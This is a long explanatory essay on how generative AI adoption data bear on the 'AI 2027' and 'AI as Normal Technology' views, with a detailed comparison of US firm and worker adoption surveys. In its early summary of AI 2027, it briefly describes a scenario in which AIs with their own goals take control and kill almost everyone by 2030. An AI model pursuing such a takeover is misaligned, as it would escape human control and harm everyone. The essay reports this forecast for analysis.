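# What the speed of generative AI adoption says about pace-first and diffusion-first views of AI's future

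## The two views and the question put to the adoption data

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material in response to a request, usually typed in ordinary language. It reached a mass audience in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Economists and government statisticians have since surveyed people and firms about whether they use it, and some of the companies that sell it have published their own records of its use.

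Most working-age Americans now use generative AI, but most US firms report no use of AI. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that 54.6% of US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release, up ten percentage points from a year earlier. They count anyone who uses it for any purpose, at work or outside it, according to the notes to their quarterly data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The Census Bureau put the share of US firms using AI at about 18% at the end of 2025, a figure that the trade publication TechInformed took from a Federal Reserve staff note.

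These numbers don't contradict each other, since one is a count of people and the other a count of firms. But what they imply for the next decade depends on what one thinks drives AI's effects on the world. The pace-first view holds that the main driver is how fast AI capabilities improve, while the diffusion-first view holds that it is how fast people and organisations put AI to use. The best-known statements of the two views appeared in April 2025, coincidentally just two weeks apart.

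### The pace-first view: "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The story follows from OpenBrain's decision to make its models good at AI research before anything else, because the more of its own research it can automate, the faster it can pull away from its rivals in the United States and China. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his coauthors think real companies are already making the same decision.

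AI 2027 tracks the result with a number called the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only algorithms, meaning better methods of turning computing power into performance. AI 2027 estimates that algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which keeps growing at its ordinary rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

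From there, better models do more of the research, which yields still better models, and the multiplier climbs from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a model that codes better than its best engineer. It runs 200,000 copies, which the authors equate to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because research also requires choosing which experiments are worth running and having the computing power to run them. As the models get better at choosing experiments, the multiplier reaches 10 in June and about 50 in September. By December the company has superintelligence, which the authors define as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

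The rest of the world changes mostly after that. In the ending the authors thought more likely, the AIs spread through government, and robots build more robots from 2028. By 2030, AIs that have their own goals control nearly everything and kill almost everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down and humans keep control.

Ordinary adoption plays a very small part in AI 2027's scenario. OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house and releases a cheaper, weaker one to the public in July 2027. The Department of Defense starts contracting for AI in late 2026, but slow procurement delays its integration without holding up AI development. Customers matter mainly because they help pay for computing. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain $35 billion of revenue in 2026 against $40 billion of computing costs, so a collapse in demand would leave investors to cover much more of the cost. Unless that happens,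 AI can keep speeding up AI research while most offices carry on as before.

This is the laboratory version of the pace-first view, which holds that AI used inside AI companies is enough to speed up progress, whatever other firms do. The economy-wide version adds that the rest of the economy quickly takes up better models. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, defends parts of both in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to its diffusion-first critics. It argues that the adopters that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so the usual reasons for slow adoption barely apply to them. The group also argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, so studies of cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts are misleading. A doctor can consult a chatbot without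 waiting for the hospital to buy, install and approve anything.

The dates deserve less weight than the mechanism, which is what adoption data can support or undermine. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They tried to get the large points right and knew that many of the particulars were unlikely. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. The mechanism would work in much the same way if it started in 2032.

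### The diffusion-first view: "AI as Normal Technology"

In the essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University use "normal" to put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. Their guide to the essay, published in September 2025 in a newsletter with the same name as the essay, summarizes the thesis. They argue that a long causal chain separates a gain in AI capability from its effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when a company develops it.

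The chain has four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, gives each one an example, a way of measuring it and some speed limits:

| Stage | Example | What to measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods and capabilities | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
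| Application in products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps its users | A model can do a task but can't do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The gap between the first two stages is wider than it looks. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions, and a tool that occasionally invents a precedent is hard to rely on in legal practice. Adoption moves only as fast as people change their habits. Adaptation is the slowest and least predictable stage because it usually requires many parties to act together. Narayanan compares it to the electrification of factories,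 where owners had to reorganise production around the new source of power. The guide uses air traffic control as an example of how a stage can stall, since it still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger claim that the earlier stages also depend on the later ones. Without that dependence, fast enough invention could conceivably speed up every stage after it. Steve Newman, who went through the essay step by step in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, illustrates the claim with AlphaZero and self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed about three hours of training to play chess better than any human, because it could play against itself. Self-driving cars have taken two decades, because their developers learn from real roads and safety limits how far they can expand each round of trials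 beyond the one before. If most valuable work is more like driving than like chess, inventors have to wait for users. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that their argument for slow impact would stand even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast.

News about capabilities is therefore nearly irrelevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and some of them grew more sympathetic to the essay, the two objected that their thesis had never depended on AI progress stalling. They wrote that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against it either. That makes adoption data the natural place to test the view, but Narayanan and Kapoor also think institutions *should* go slowly where errors are dangerous, and they describe the thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction. A hospital's slow adoption may therefore reflect how technologies spread, or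 the hospital may be following good advice.

### Where the two chains part

In November 2025 the two teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its central concept is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, faster and more cheaply. Both teams accept that until strong AGI exists, AI will behave like a normal technology and spread fairly gradually, and that if strong AGI arrived and went into use within a decade, nothing would be normal. By then Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had moved their median dates for strong AGI to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively.

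They disagree about whether a laboratory can build such a system by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't, because a system has to learn from the world it will work in, which limits how fast it can improve. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the decades of road trials for self-driving cars show only how much data present systems need, and future systems may need far less. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the bottlenecks lie outside the machine, so improving its design can't remove them. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems start improving their own successors.

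The driving example helps each side a little. A quicker learner would need fewer miles to become competent, but just as many to prove that it rarely kills anyone, because a short trial can't establish a low accident rate, however clever the driver is. AI research is a much easier case, since a failed training run costs money but injures nobody, and the company can judge the result without asking a regulator. The laboratory version therefore starts in the sector where the diffusion-first argument is weakest. It looks weaker at the next step, where an AI that has become superb at AI research has to be equally good at work whose lessons are hard to get outside factories, clinics and ministries.

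### Breadth, intensity and integration

In this dispute, "adoption" can mean that people have tried a tool, that they use it every day, or that their employer has changed its procedures. These measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical firm with 100 employees, 80 might have tried a chatbot and ten might use one every day, while the firm has not changed a single procedure.

Breadth, which economists call the extensive margin, is the share of people or firms that use AI at all. In this firm it is 80%, if having tried a chatbot counts as use. Intensity, or the intensive margin, is how much the users use it, measured for example in hours or tasks. Only ten of the firm's 80 users use it daily. If each of the ten spends one hour of an eight-hour day with the chatbot, and everyone else's use is negligible, AI plays a part in 10 of the firm's 800 daily working hours, or 1.25%. Integration is the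 degree to which a firm has built AI into its regular functions and changed its work to fit, and this firm has none. Reports that four in five of its staff have taken up AI and that its work has not changed could both be true.

Real data follow the same pattern. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes American workers' use of AI as widespread but shallow. Narayanan makes the point by comparing an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, with an estimate that this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project doubts that hours are the right measure, pointing out that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon changed retail. This is a fair objection to treating intensity of use as importance, but it doesn't address integration. Amazon mattered because warehouses, deliveries and rival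 shops reorganised around it.

The two views also concern different firms. If the invented company sells insurance, its unchanged procedures are what the diffusion-first view would lead us to expect, and they have no bearing on the laboratory version. If it trains AI models, the same facts would count against the laboratory version, which requires AI to be doing a large part of the work there.

### What scenario writers vary first

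Scenario writers can't vary everything, so they choose what to vary based on their view of what causes what. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, documents this choice well. The team began with 25 candidate parameters and kept nine, preferring those that didn't merely follow from others. It kept "automated AI R&D", meaning AI that can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. It dropped "quick AI uptake", meaning more than a billion weekly users, reasoning that the number of users depends heavily on what the systems can do, as well as on competition and on whether safeguards work.

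Nine yes-or-no parameters allow 512 combinations. The team pruned and grouped these into five core scenarios with two endings each, arranged by whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual and whether one developer or several lead. None of the nine parameters sets the speed of adoption. A scenario's narrative can describe capability advancing quickly while most organisations stay as they are, but the method doesn't generate that future as a separate scenario.

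CFG's reason for the cut is sensible for breadth, which is what a figure of a billion weekly users measures. It is much less convincing for integration, which Narayanan and Kapoor say depends on law, habit and organisation as well as on the model. A diffusion-first writer would instead hold capability fixed and vary how quickly insurers, hospitals and ministries rewrite their procedures. That would still leave many possible scenarios, since Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology guide calls the social effects of AI three to five years out anyone's guess, even if only current capabilities spread. They decline to write such scenarios themselves, and when the "AI 2027" team asked what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would look much like 2025.

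The choice of view also affects which evidence a writer follows afterwards. Someone working from "AI 2027" follows benchmarks and any sign of how much AI speeds up research inside the leading companies, and may give little weight to a survey in which most firms report no use. Someone working from "AI as Normal Technology" reads that survey closely and may give little weight to the next model. A writer committed to neither view needs measures that would differ early between the two futures. The joint statement in Asterisk calls for such measures, and its authors were still working on them when it appeared.

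## Writing down what each view predicts about adoption

In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", and Sayash Kapoor attended a two-day workshop where they looked for a near-term development that the two camps strongly disagreed about. They didn't find one, which surprised all of them, according to the joint statement in Asterisk. If both camps expect roughly the same next few years, adoption figures from those years will seem to fit either view unless someone works out beforehand where the predictions differ.

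If each view's predictions aren't written down first, people can interpret the same figure in different ways. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its release. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, treats this as a clear example of fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their AI as Normal Technology guide, call a popular chart of this growth irrelevant because two months is too short for people to change how they work. They also observe that each side seems to grow more certain of its own interpretation as more evidence comes in.

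Suppose a survey finds that most firms have rebuilt their work around AI. A pace-first writer can say that better models removed the barriers, and a diffusion-first writer can say that firms have had several years to learn. If the survey instead finds that hardly any firms have done so, the diffusion-first writer can count this as support, and the pace-first writer can reply that only the AI companies ever mattered. Each answer is reasonable on its own. But if a view can fit either result, neither result supports it, because evidence favours a view only if it was more probable under that view than under the rival.

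By late 2026, nobody can write these predictions without knowing the data. The next best approach is to derive them from each view's mechanism and from what its proponents published in 2025, and then leave them unchanged.

### Four versions of the two views

The economy-wide version of the pace-first view needs a reason why firms would adopt AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Newman, in Second Thoughts, suggests two that its supporters could give. Firms had to reorganise around earlier technologies, but a flexible enough AI might adapt to the job as it is. A few bold adopters, such as startups or companies that treat regulations the way Uber treated taxi laws, might also outcompete cautious firms and force them to follow. If either is right, firms in most industries should change soon after models become good enough.

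The laboratory version needs only a handful of companies to use AI well, and those companies build the AI themselves.

People who hold the diffusion-first view disagree about how long the lags are. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last decades. Narayanan points out in his slides that the internet now mediates most knowledge work, which would have sounded crazy at the start, yet its effects on productivity were small and the process took a few decades. In a conversation with O'Reilly, he added that even the product stage is still early. People expect software to behave the same way every time, and developers are still working out how to make unreliable language models meet that expectation.

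A forecaster can accept the whole causal chain and still expect lags of a few years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), for example, starts from a framework by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which AI's effect on productivity growth depends partly on the share of economic activity that AI tools touch. Its adoption timeline draws on the commercial web and cloud computing. Both reached firms over connections and computers that many already had, while electrification meant rebuilding the factory, so such a forecast depends heavily on the choice of precedent. The internet can be a precedent for either short or long lags, depending on whether one counts firms that went online or work that changed as a result.

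Narayanan and Kapoor accept a small part of the case for shorter lags. In the 1990s, households had to wait for PC prices to fall before they could go online, but nobody has to wait like that to use a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor think removing this delay has probably made diffusion "slightly faster", while someone who expects lags of a few years thinks it has made diffusion much faster.

### What "AI 2027" forecast and how its authors graded it

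*AI 2027* predicted that general-purpose agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions, would struggle to find widespread use in mid-2025. Companies would advertise them as personal assistants that could order a burrito. A footnote adds that most people would at first refuse to let an agent buy anything unsupervised. Specialised agents would meanwhile begin to transform coding and research, and many companies would find ways to fit agents into their workflows. By late 2026, AI would have taken some jobs and created others, and the job market for junior software engineers would be in turmoil. The stock market would have risen 30% in a year, led by AI suppliers and the companies that had integrated AI assistants most successfully.

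A diffusion-first writer could agree with most of this. The chapters on 2025 and 2026 give figures for revenue, valuations and computing power, but none for the share of firms that use AI or the share of work hours it assists.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Agents had struggled to find widespread use, as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The project judged the passage about companies fitting agents into their workflows "broadly accurate". But the passage's phrase "many companies" is so loose that the prediction could hardly have failed, and the grade doesn't give a number either.

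An AI Digest survey, which asked people at the start of 2025 to forecast that year's AI progress, gives a cleaner test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview". According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. The leading AI companies' combined revenue, however, was about twice what respondents expected. Anyone who assumed that use always lags behind the expectations of capability forecasters would have predicted the reverse, though sales can grow a great deal before customers reorganise anything.

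"AI 2027" did worse on the measure that matters most to the laboratory version. It predicted that AI would speed up software research at the leading company 1.9 times by the end of 2026. When the authors graded it, they judged progress on this measure to be behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. They cited mixed evidence. In a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. In a later survey, the median estimate from Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding speed. Even if the staff were right, research as a whole would speed up by much less, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

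In August 2026 the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put reality at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. It also introduced a forecast based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simple form of the method assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs are:

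- an uplift of 2 in August 2026,
- a doubling time of five months,
- an uplift of 20 at the point where the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

The added part must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would come in the spring of 2028. The same inputs imply an uplift of 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June 2027.

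This prediction about adoption inside AI companies could start to fail within months, but uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound on present uplift, while an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 gave an average of 4. With estimates that far apart, a forecast could be wrong for some time before anyone could show it.

The update also comes closer than anything else either camp has written to a rule for how adoption responds to better models. It finds that the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The team acknowledges that other things affect revenue, such as how much of its computing power a company devotes to serving customers. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of adoption because a few heavy spenders can raise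 it as much as many light ones. The earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. That is evidence of intense use by programmers, but not of adoption in other industries such as insurance.

The team's forecast dates have moved in both directions. FutureSearch, whose forecasters studied the team's timeline models before publication, had expected superhuman coders to take longer, partly because of bottlenecks in research. FutureSearch says Kokotajlo and Lifland moved towards that view during 2025 and moved back in the first quarter of 2026. Revising a forecast is fine, but the later version shouldn't get credit for matching data that prompted the revision.

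### What Narayanan and Kapoor made of the 40% figure

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument from adoption data is that although 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, their use made up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The corresponding gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures are a quarter of those for hours, which implies that an hour of work with AI was counted as about 25% more productive than an hour without it.

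*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a working paper, reports the surveys behind the figure, which cover Americans aged 18 to 64. In late 2024, 23% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the week before they were surveyed, and 9% had used it every work day. If the 23% worked 40-hour weeks, 0.5% of all work hours comes to about 50 minutes a week for each of them, and 3.5% comes to about six hours. Someone who spends 50 minutes a week with a chatbot may only be trying it out, but someone who spends six hours probably relies on it. The 40% adoption figure for adults is therefore a poor guide to how much work AI assists, and how much the 23% used it at work remains very uncertain.

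The paper also uses the same surveys to make a more favorable comparison. It finds that, counting from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI spread at work as fast as the personal computer, and spread overall faster than either the PC or the internet. In one version, generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years, while the PC reached only 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that PCs were expensive and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent with each technology. Depending on the measure, they write, generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC. Their point about price is a good one, but their point about hours remains a possibility until someone compares the hours of early PC users with those of chatbot users.

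Their guide of September 2025 makes the general argument that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. For example, almost a year after "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Some of that gap exists because people don't need such a model for simple requests, such as a recipe. But the guide also reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. That fits the diffusion-first emphasis on products, but it also suggests that some barriers to adoption can fall quickly.

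Their other example is from medicine. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that total included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and they describe it themselves as a very weak claim. Data can do little to support or refute a near-tautology, but it can help show how long the lags are, because a lag of decades and a lag of five years lead to visibly different survey results.

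### The predictions side by side

The joint statement limits what one can attribute to either camp. Both sets of authors expect AI to spread gradually until strong AGI exists, with industries handing over tasks only as they become convinced that the systems are reliable and build the infrastructure and workflows to use them. In November 2025, both expected the world in early 2029 to look basically the same, with people still employed to do most things. The "AI 2027" authors add in a note that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI. Their expectations for ordinary firms before then are therefore much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to the economy-wide version, even though their group has defended parts of that version elsewhere.

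Neither camp has published expected values for most of the measures below, so the entries give directions and rough timescales. They describe what we should expect under each version before AI reaches that threshold.

| Measure | Pace-first, economy-wide | Pace-first, laboratory | Diffusion-first, lags of decades | Diffusion-first, lags of a few years | Do the views differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
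| Consumer uptake | Fast | Fast, but the mechanism doesn't need it | Fast for a free product, with mostly light use | Fast, with use deepening over a few years | **No** on breadth |
| Firm integration | Common in most industries within a year or two of capable models | Almost no prediction | Rare for many years, even where staff use AI | Rare at first, common within five to ten years | **Yes**, except for the laboratory version |
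| Work hours assisted | Rise steeply after each large gain in capability | Almost no prediction outside AI companies | Stay low and rise slowly | Start low and rise clearly each year | **Yes**, except for the laboratory version |
| Use inside AI companies | Heavy, with other industries close behind | Heavy, and research speeds up markedly | Possibly heavy, but outside bottlenecks limit the gain | Possibly heavy, with a limited gain | **Yes**, on the speed-up more than on the use |
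| Response of adoption to better models | Strong and quick across the economy | Strong inside AI companies, unspecified elsewhere | Weak, because habits, rules and organisation set the pace | Moderate and delayed, with better products mattering as much | **Yes** |

The first row can't separate the views because a free chatbot faces few of the obstacles that slow a technology's adoption. The user already owns a phone or a computer, pays nothing, needs no manager's permission and can stop at any time. On the pace-first view, people sign up quickly because the product is capable, while on the diffusion-first view they do so because it is free and easy to try, and the slow stages come later. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the usual comparisons are skewed in ChatGPT's favor. Facebook and Instagram became useful only as a person's friends joined, Spotify began by invitation and Netflix charged a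 subscription. They also note that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. This is a fair criticism of the chart, but correcting it wouldn't separate the views, since both predict rapid sign-ups.

Two cells are nearly empty for the laboratory version because its mechanism hardly involves ordinary firms. Those firms matter only as customers, and an AI company can earn the money it needs from programmers and consumers even if no insurer changes its procedures. A survey in which most firms report not using AI is therefore about as likely under the laboratory version as under the diffusion-first view. Such a survey is strong evidence against the economy-wide version, provided that the models were good enough for those firms' work at the time.

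That proviso makes the economy-wide version harder to refute, since its defenders can always say that models aren't good enough yet. The last row helps with this problem. If capability drives adoption, adoption should flatten when models stop improving. If learning and reorganisation drive it, adoption should keep rising for years afterwards, because firms are still catching up with what they already have. Differences between firms at a single date are informative too. Two firms in the same industry can buy the same model on the same day, so if only one has rebuilt its work around AI, the model can't be the reason.

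Heavy use of AI at AI companies would not by itself show which view is right. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that engineers there use AI all day, because they think the bottlenecks lie outside the technology. The laboratory version also requires research to get much faster, and the speed-up to grow as the models improve. Heavy use with little speed-up would therefore count against it. Both diffusion-first versions predict a limited gain, so a large and growing speed-up would count against them.

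People can change versions when the data go against them. Someone who expected quick change across the economy may fall back on the laboratory version after seeing how few firms have integrated AI. But if they decide that low adoption among insurers doesn't hurt their view, they can't later count high adoption among insurers in its favour. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the equivalent rule for model releases, since they count neither disappointing models for their view nor impressive ones against it. They would have to make a similar concession on timing. If most firms have rebuilt their work around AI by 2030, the version that predicts lags of decades will have failed, even if the stages come in the order they described.

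## Choosing a measure of adoption

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares three American surveys from the last weeks of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, the figure TechInformed reported. About 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and about 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI. A diffusion-first writer could accurately quote the 18% from this note, and a pace-first writer the 78%.

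Such a spread isn't new. Allen cites a review of 16 surveys by Crane, Green and Soto, in which estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ran from about 5% to 40%. The three surveys differ in nearly every respect that could affect the answer:

| | Census Bureau business survey | Real-Time Population Survey | Atlanta Fed executive survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 18%, December 2025 | 41%, November 2025 | 78%, November 2025 |
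| Who answers | Whoever replies for the business | A worker | A senior executive |
| What counts as use | AI in any business function | Generative AI for one's own job | Any of seven kinds of technology, including robotics and autonomous vehicles |
| Period | The last two weeks | No fixed period | Present use |
| How the answers count | Each firm counts once | Each worker counts once | Each firm counts in proportion to its workers |

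### Why the figures are so far apart

The last row is the easiest to underestimate. For example, a group of 100 firms might have 90 small firms with 5 workers each, 15% of which use AI, and 10 large firms with 300 workers each, 40% of which use it. Then 13.5 small firms and 4 large ones use AI, or 17.5% of all firms. The small firms that use AI employ 67.5 people and the large ones employ 1,200, which together is about 37% of the 3,450 workers. The employment-weighted rate is therefore about twice the ordinary one.

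The real economy is just as lopsided. According to Allen, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms have only 27% of the jobs. The 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees have 56%. An employment-weighted rate therefore mostly reflects adoption by large firms. It also counts everyone who works at a firm that uses AI, including people who have never used a chatbot.

Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis are probably the biggest reason for the disagreement. This seems unlikely for the gap between 18% and 78%. JBizNews (2026) reported that the Census Bureau's figure for November 2025 to January 2026 rises from 18% to roughly 32% when larger employers count for more, so weighting explains about 14 of the 60 points. Another 24 points are the difference between the executive survey's figures for any AI (78%) and for large language models alone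 (54%). They represent workers at firms that have, say, machine learning or robots but no language model. The remaining 22 points must come from the questions, the people who answer them, or which firms take part.

The wording of the executive survey probably raises the adoption rate it reports. An executive reading a list of seven technologies may remember a warehouse robot that they wouldn't have thought of if asked about AI in general. Allen adds that senior leaders may now feel pressure to present their firms as AI users. The Census Bureau's respondents may instead underreport AI use, because the bureau originally designed its question to capture only significant use, and firms may still read it that way.

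The figures give some support for this. If a firm counted as a user whenever anyone there used AI, the share of workers who use it could never exceed the share who work at such firms. Yet 41% of workers say they use generative AI for their jobs, while only 32% work at firms that report AI use to the Census Bureau. The two surveys don't cover quite the same workers, since the bureau leaves out government agencies, but the most likely explanation is that many people use a chatbot at work while their employer answers "no". In that case, even under the broad wording, "the firm uses AI" refers more to a decision by the firm than to a habit among its staff.

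The share of workers who count as AI users also depends on how recently and how often they must have used it. In the November 2025 survey, 41% of all workers used generative AI for their job, 35% had done so at least once in the previous week, and 12% had done so every day that week.

### The surveys and what they miss

The U.S. Census Bureau measures adoption with the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and divides it into six panels of roughly 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business receives the survey every twelve weeks for a year. The sample covers employers in most industries but excludes farms, railroads and public administration.

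No other American source covers firms of every size so well, but participation is voluntary. Allen puts responses at about 20,000 per survey in late 2025, or one for every ten businesses approached. The bureau corrects for uneven response by state, industry and size, but its top size group for this correction starts at 20 employees, so it groups a firm of 30 people with one of 30,000. The correction also can't remove the bias that would arise if firms that use AI are more willing to respond than similar firms that don't use it.

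A business chooses "yes", "no" or "do not know". Between 10% and 11% chose "do not know" in the last four surveys of 2025, and the bureau keeps these firms in the total when it calculates percentages. Without them, the 18% would be about 20%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* includes predictive analytics and voice recognition in its definition of AI, so a firm can answer "yes" without using generative AI. A shop that tried a chatbot once in the past fortnight also gives the same answer as an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department. The survey can't test the laboratory version because it would count OpenAI as one firm, the same as any small business.

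The Real-Time Population Survey comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming, whose findings on US adults opened this account. Its module on generative AI gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses a quarter and has asked workers since August 2024 whether they use generative AI for their job. It also asks how often, so it measures intensity as well as breadth. But workers can report only the use they recognise, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which tracks several adoption surveys, warns that self-reports may miss AI built into other software, such as autocomplete. Workers also usually can't tell the researchers whether their employer has changed its procedures or only allows them to use chatbots.

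In November 2025, 1,032 executives answered the AI questions in the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty. Over a quarter of them worked at firms with 250 or more employees, so the sample suits an employment-weighted estimate. Even without weights, the adoption rate was 69%, but this doesn't represent American firms as a whole, because businesses with fewer than 50 employees made up only 38% of the sample. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) used this survey in *Firm Data on AI*, along with others covering nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. According to Allen, they argue that executives are best placed to describe a firm's use of AI.

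That seems right for a system the company bought, but less so for chatbots employees use on their own phones. Allen calls the executive survey's estimate a good upper bound on workers' access to AI tools. But a worker can have access even where the executive reports none, so the bound isn't strict. Early surveys of generative AI at work found a fair amount of use that managers didn't know about or hadn't approved, although Allen doubts this still explains much of the difference between surveys.

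### Payments, managers and chat logs

Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, so it can see what its customers buy. Its AI index is the share of those customers that paid for an AI product or service in a given month. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the index at 46.6% for December 2025, more than twice the Census Bureau's figure for that month.

Payment data don't depend on anyone's memory or on what a manager thinks AI is, but they have other faults, which *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) sets out. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses, all drawn from Ramp's transaction data, and companies that choose Ramp may differ from those that don't. The index misses free tools and anything a firm buys through another channel, and it includes subscriptions that nobody uses, so it can understate or overstate adoption. Still, a payment shows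 that someone thought the tool was worth paying for, which a "yes" in a survey doesn't.

The consulting firm McKinsey reports a much higher figure. Nearly nine in ten respondents to its 2026 survey said that their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. The survey ran from May 4 to June 8 and had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, whose answers McKinsey weighted by each country's contribution to world output. Benaich points out that 36% of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The survey is reasonable evidence about the kind of organisation that responds to McKinsey, but we can't use it to estimate the share of the world's firms that use AI, because most firms are small and had no chance to affect the result.

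An earlier McKinsey figure and the Atlanta Fed's employment-weighted rate are both 78%, but this is a coincidence, because McKinsey's figure is a share of organisations and the Atlanta Fed's is a share of workers. In *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, Brown (2026) admits to having based an argument on the McKinsey figure while complaining that McKinsey hadn't defined "adopted".

AI providers also have logs of what people type into their products. A log records what someone did, at the time, in far more detail than a questionnaire could. But logs leave out non-users, so they can't give an adoption rate. They also don't show users' occupations, and each log covers only one company's product. Brown reports that when Bick and his coauthors compared their survey with logs from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, the four sources differed sharply on what people use AI for. Logs from Claude, Anthropic's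 chatbot, are still the best source on how people use Claude, but Brown now considers it a mistake to have treated a measure based on them as representative of the whole workforce.

### How a new question nearly doubled the Census rate

Starting in September 2023, the U.S. Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. On November 17, 2025, it replaced that phrase with "any of its business functions". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the older phrase was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails.

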